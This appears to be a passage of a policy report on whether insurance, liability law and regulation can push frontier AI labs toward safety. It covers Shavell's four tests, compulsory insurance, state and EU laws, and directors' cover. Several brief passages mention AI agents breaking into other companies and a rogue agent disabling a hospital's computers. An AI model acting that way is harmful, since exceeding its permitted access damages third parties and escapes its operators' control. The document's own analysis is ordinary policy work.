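Schwarcz and Wolff argue that rules imposed before any harm occurs are "the only viable path to changing how companies safeguard their AI models". They would start by requiring labs to report harms and carry out audits and tests. They expect regulators to make mistakes and to struggle with many of the problems that cyber insurers failed to solve, but they think waiting would be worse. Congress did not require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks until 2022, ten years after officials had asked insurers how to expand the cyber insurance market.

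In 2025 a California working group suggested that insurance alone could make AI companies bear the costs they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) objected in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that "Insurance likely will not work without liability". A lab has nothing to insure if no court would make it pay for a harm.

Schwarcz and Wolff want new laws that would work even if insurers did nothing. Trout also wants new laws, but ones that would make insurers more effective.

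### Shavell's four tests

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by Steven Shavell, the economist who modelled the judgment-proof problem, sets out four tests for choosing between liability and regulation. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions and makes it pay for harm afterwards, while regulation sets the precautions in advance. The tests also apply to financial pressure, because insurers and investors mostly pass on losses that liability creates.

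Shavell's first test is who knows more about the risk. Suppose a precaution would prevent $50 million of expected harm a year at each of two labs, but would cost one lab $20 million a year and the other $60 million. If both labs had to pay for all the harm they caused, only the first would adopt it, and society would gain $30 million. A regulator who did not know the costs might require the precaution at both labs, for a gain of $20 million. But if the labs expected to pay for only a fifth of the harm, neither would adopt it and society would gain nothing, so the regulator's uniform rule would do better than liability.

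Labs know their own models better than officials do, which is a reason to rely on liability rather than statute. But their advantage is smaller than it looks. Anthropic admits that it cannot fully assess its models' safety, and governments have classified information about weapons and foreign hackers that labs lack.

The judgment-proof problem applies here too, because a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Anthropic could compensate the victims of most accidents, but not those of a $5 trillion disaster. A rule has an advantage for disasters that large because it applies while the lab is still solvent.

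Shavell also considered whether anyone would sue. A company may escape a lawsuit if its victims each lose only a little, if the harm appears years later, or if nobody can trace it. All three could happen with AI. If a chatbot's bad advice costs ten million people $20 each, they lose $200 million in total, but few will call a lawyer. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. After an extinction there would be no one to sue, and Noema adds that a big enough catastrophe could also stop the courts from working. A lab that expects to pay in only one case out of five has as much reason to prevent $1 billion of harm as it would have to prevent $200 million if it always paid.

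The last test is the cost of running each system. Lawsuits cost money only after something goes wrong, while inspections cost money every year. That favours liability for ordinary businesses that use AI, since auditing a million of them at $50,000 each would cost $50 billion a year. But auditing the roughly ten frontier labs at $10 million each would cost only $100 million a year. The expected savings would cover that if the audits cut the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by 0.002 percentage points.

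The tests therefore favour liability for everyday mistakes and rules for catastrophes. Shavell himself concluded that society should generally use both.

### What pricing needs from law

Cyber insurance grew out of a statute. In 2002 California passed the first American law that required companies to tell people when hackers had exposed their personal data, so victims knew whom to sue. By 2015 companies had begun to buy insurance against the legal expenses of a breach, which averaged $1.07 million according to a survey that Schwarcz and Wolff cite.

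The liability rule also affects how an insurer tries to reduce its losses. Suppose a lab has a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million accident and would lose the resulting lawsuit half the time. Its insurer expects to pay $2.5 million a year. A $1 million safeguard would halve the chance of an accident, and $0.5 million spent on lawyers would halve the chance of losing in court. Either one would cut the insurer's expected payout by $1.25 million, so it prefers the lawyers, who cost less but do nothing to prevent the accident. If the lab had to pay regardless of fault, the safeguard would cut the expected payout by $2.5 million and the lawyers wouldn't reduce it at all.

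Trout recommends such a no-fault rule for AI catastrophes and points to factory accidents as a precedent. American states made employers responsible for workers' injuries in the 1910s, and insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into the factories. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery contributed too. *Insuring emerging risks* (2024) also recommends strict liability, but only for some AI harms. It would ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, perhaps including self-driving cars.

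Lawmakers have mostly moved away from AI liability. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies liable for some of the harm their models caused. SB 53, which he signed a year later, does not focus on liability, as Schwarcz and Wolff point out. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the withdrawal, according to Tech Policy Press.

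### Compulsory insurance

A legislature could require frontier labs to buy insurance. Massachusetts began requiring this of drivers in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS.

1. It names the companies that need cover, such as any company that trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. It sets the minimum amount and the harms a policy must include, so that insurers cannot exclude the main dangers.
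3. It specifies who may sell the policy. Trout would not accept an insurer that the lab owns by itself.
4. The lab files proof of cover before it trains or releases a model.
5. If the insurer cancels the policy, the lab has to stop until it finds another.

Threatening to cancel coverage would give insurers much more influence than offering a discount. If an insurer demanded a $100 million safeguard, refusing could cost Anthropic about $5.65 billion in revenue for every month it had to stop selling its models. Data-centre owners could help enforce the law by asking for proof of insurance, as ports do with tankers.

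A requirement to carry insurance fails if insurers don't sell enough of it. Suppose the law required each of five labs to carry $20 billion in coverage, but insurers would cover only $50 billion in total. Two labs could buy the full amount, and the other three would have to close. Those two might be the labs that offered the highest premiums rather than the safest ones. Legislators would probably waive the rule before they let that happen, and labs that expected a waiver would have less reason to satisfy insurers.

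If legislators required only the coverage that insurers already sell, the law would change little. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of coverage, which is less than two days of Anthropic's revenue.

A large minimum would also hit small companies hardest. If $20 billion of cover cost $600 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 1% of its revenue, while a start-up with $1 billion in revenue would pay 60%. Legislators could set a lower minimum for smaller companies, but a small lab might train a dangerous model.

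Trout would first encourage the labs to form a mutual insurer. If they did not, he would consider making cover compulsory and more or less forcing insurers to provide it through a joint-underwriting company, which pools their money to cover risks that none of them wants to take on alone. American nuclear plants buy their liability insurance from such a pool. He expects this approach to lead to higher premiums and more hostile relations with the labs than a mutual would.

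### What current measures require

The main measures adopted by late 2026 mostly require or encourage frontier labs to publish information and let outsiders check it, and none requires labs to buy insurance.

| Measure | What it asks for | Outside check | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report critical incidents | Yearly independent audit | In force 2027; audits from 2028 |
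| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No audit required | In force 2027 |
| California SB 813 | The state sets up a voluntary system of independent verifiers | Only if a company chooses it | In force 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors join a state registry and meet standards of independence | Applies to auditors, not labs | Signed September 2026 |
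| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report incidents | Regulators can demand documents and test models | Duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies monitor their models, check their own controls and report to a board committee | Auditor or evaluator, with no common testing method | Signed September 2026; voluntary |

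Illinois goes furthest on audits by requiring one every year. California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act require similar disclosures but no yearly audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk to include a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, so insurers should be able to read at least part of each audit.

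Illinois's governor signed the state's frontier AI law in July 2026, but its audit requirement does not start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Models less than six months old bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, so about three generations of models may pass before the requirement takes effect.

California's two laws deal with the shortage of trustworthy verifiers and auditors. Under SB 813, verifiers must have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 creates a registry for auditors, according to CIO Dive. Investors could refuse to lend to a lab that had not hired an approved verifier, but a lab with plenty of cash could ignore those investors.

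The compulsory laws' effect on behaviour depends partly on their penalties. SB 53 caps a fine at $1 million, and the RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, 3% of a year's revenue is about $2 billion. A lab that saved $100 million a year by skipping a required precaution would lose money on average if its yearly chance of a $2 billion fine were above 5%. A single American fine would cost far less than the precaution, although a lab might also worry about its reputation or a court order.

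The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require independent audits, incident reports and plans for managing severe risks, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It would license competing private verifiers and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work failed in practice. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom (2026), praised the bill as a step towards "a competitive market of independent verifiers", which it would create by law. One sponsor's office says the bill would also replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules.

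### Could directors' insurance give the White House accord force?

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Trump called it "morally binding", but it created no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The companies agreed only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). They also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could create legal trouble because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders*, 2026).

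Sacks suggested that insurers could deny directors' and officers' cover over an internal safety report, an idea meant to give the accord force, according to Hindustan Times. Each company has promised that its staff and auditors will report to a board committee. Without that cover, an executive who ignored such a report might have to pay a legal claim personally.

Insurers already ask AI companies about their governance, and the answers can become warranties that an insurer uses to deny a claim, according to Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026). For example, if a lab stated in its application that its board resolved every serious safety report within 30 days, but the board had left one open for a year, the insurer might refuse to pay.

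However, executives often don't need the insurance, because their company pays claims against them. They need it mainly when the law bars the company from paying or the company goes bankrupt. Claims Journal's *Nvidia's Insurance Protects Board But Not Company Coffers From Litigation* (2026) reports that Nvidia has up to $950 million of cover for its directors and officers but none for securities claims against the company itself. If shareholders won a fraud case against Nvidia, Nvidia would pay from its own cash whether or not its directors had cover. The largest securities settlement on record, $7.2 billion over the collapse of Enron, equals about 39 days of Anthropic's revenue.

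The policies also mostly cover lawsuits from shareholders. A hospital that lost its computers to a rogue agent would normally sue the lab, not its directors. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it, but such suits are hard to win in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Shareholders generally have to show that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for spotting problems or knowingly ignored a warning. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on such a claim about AI risk by May 2026. Even without insurance, the accord could help directors by giving them a reporting system to point to, or hurt them, since an ignored report is the evidence shareholders would need.

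The threat would also affect rich founders much less than ordinary directors. Suppose ignoring a report creates a 1% yearly chance of a $100 million personal claim, and the insurer would refuse to pay half the time. The executive would lose an average of $500,000 a year. Each of Anthropic's founders owns more than $20 billion in shares, so if releasing a model on time raised the share price by 0.1%, each would gain $20 million, which outweighs that loss. An outside director with $10 million in savings could lose everything. Sacks's suggestion would therefore work best on the independent directors who receive the reports, and they may be able to make managers act.

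Sacks's idea would work badly if the company discouraged reports. If the insurer refused only 10% of claims when no report existed, keeping quiet would cut the executive's average cost from $500,000 to $100,000. Illinois' law protects whistleblowers but the accord's four commitments do not, so the idea would be safer with a statute behind it.

Insurers may also stop covering directors for AI claims altogether. They have begun to add AI exclusions or lower limits to directors' liability policies, according to National Law Review's *The Evolving Contours of Artificial Intelligence as a D&O Exposure* (2026). Directors whose policies excluded AI claims would have no AI cover to lose, so the threat of a denied claim could not make them act on a safety report.

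### Developers beyond the reach of pricing

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab can draw on parent companies that earn most of their money elsewhere, so the labs do not need a lender's approval for their next model. Shareholders could still sell the parent's shares, but a lab that made up 5% of the parent's value would have to lose a fifth of its own value to lower the parent's share price by 1%.

Rich parent companies can also do without insurers. Rik Goyton, an insurance specialist, told Claims Journal that Nvidia probably saw no value in the cover on offer, since its balance sheet was "larger than that of many insurance companies". Lawsuits may deter such companies more than start-ups, because a rich parent can pay larger damages, but only if victims can claim the parent's assets as well as those of the subsidiary that runs the lab.

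Developers of open-weight models are harder to charge. They publish a model's files for anyone to download, so they cannot monitor its use or withdraw it, and users can remove its safeguards. Suppose such a model causes an average of $20 million of harm a year for five years. The premium for a one-year policy would reflect only a fifth of the $100 million total. A law could require the developer to insure against all five years of harm before release, but a developer that gives its model away may have no sales revenue to pay the premium. Insurers could charge businesses that use the model, but criminals who use it would not buy a policy.

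State-backed developers may not need to satisfy private investors. A government that wants a leading AI company can lend to it at a low rate, such as 2%, however risky the company is. According to CSIS, China treats insurance as part of its industrial policy and has announced measures to make AI cover for businesses cheaper and easier to buy. Cheap insurance would not reward safety unless the state attached safety conditions.

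American and European laws can reach foreign developers that do business there. The EU's duties for the most powerful models also cover open-weight models. But a developer with no staff, property or sales in Europe has little to fear from a European fine. A model is also harder to control at a border than an oil tanker, which has to dock somewhere, because people can copy the model's files from one computer to another.

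If these developers escape pricing pressure, it may also achieve less at the labs it does reach. Suppose higher premiums and longer tests make a careful lab's models 5% more expensive, and a tenth of its customers switch to a less careful rival that pays for neither.

### Which harms could pricing control?

| Harm | What pricing could do | What law would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes costly mistakes for the business that uses it | Most of the work, because the customer notices the loss and can switch | Ordinary contract law |
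| A chatbot injures someone | Some of it, if insurers expect the lab to lose in court | Clear liability rules |
| A lab's agents break into other companies | Some of it, if the victims can identify the lab | Incident reports, audits and liability |
| A disaster costs more than the lab can pay | Encourage precautions only up to the lab's assets and insurance | Safety rules and inspections before release |
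| Somebody misuses an open-weight or state-backed model from abroad | Very little | Agreements between governments |
| AI causes human extinction | Almost nothing | Limits on dangerous models, enforced in every country that can build them |

Pricing is most likely to replace statute for routine business losses. A company that loses $100,000 a month to a faulty AI agent can measure the damage, claim on its insurance and change suppliers. It needs courts to enforce its contracts, but no new AI law.

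When AI harms strangers, pricing depends much more on the law. If a lab had to disclose break-ins like those of 2026 and compensate the victims, its insurer would have a reason to demand better containment. Without those duties, a lab that kept quiet could avoid both the claim and the higher premium.

Even a well-enforced law might fail to prevent the largest disasters. Legislators can require tests, but a dangerous model may pass them. A government could instead forbid a training run until the lab had strong evidence that the model would be safe. If other countries did not do the same, a developer abroad could still train a dangerous model.
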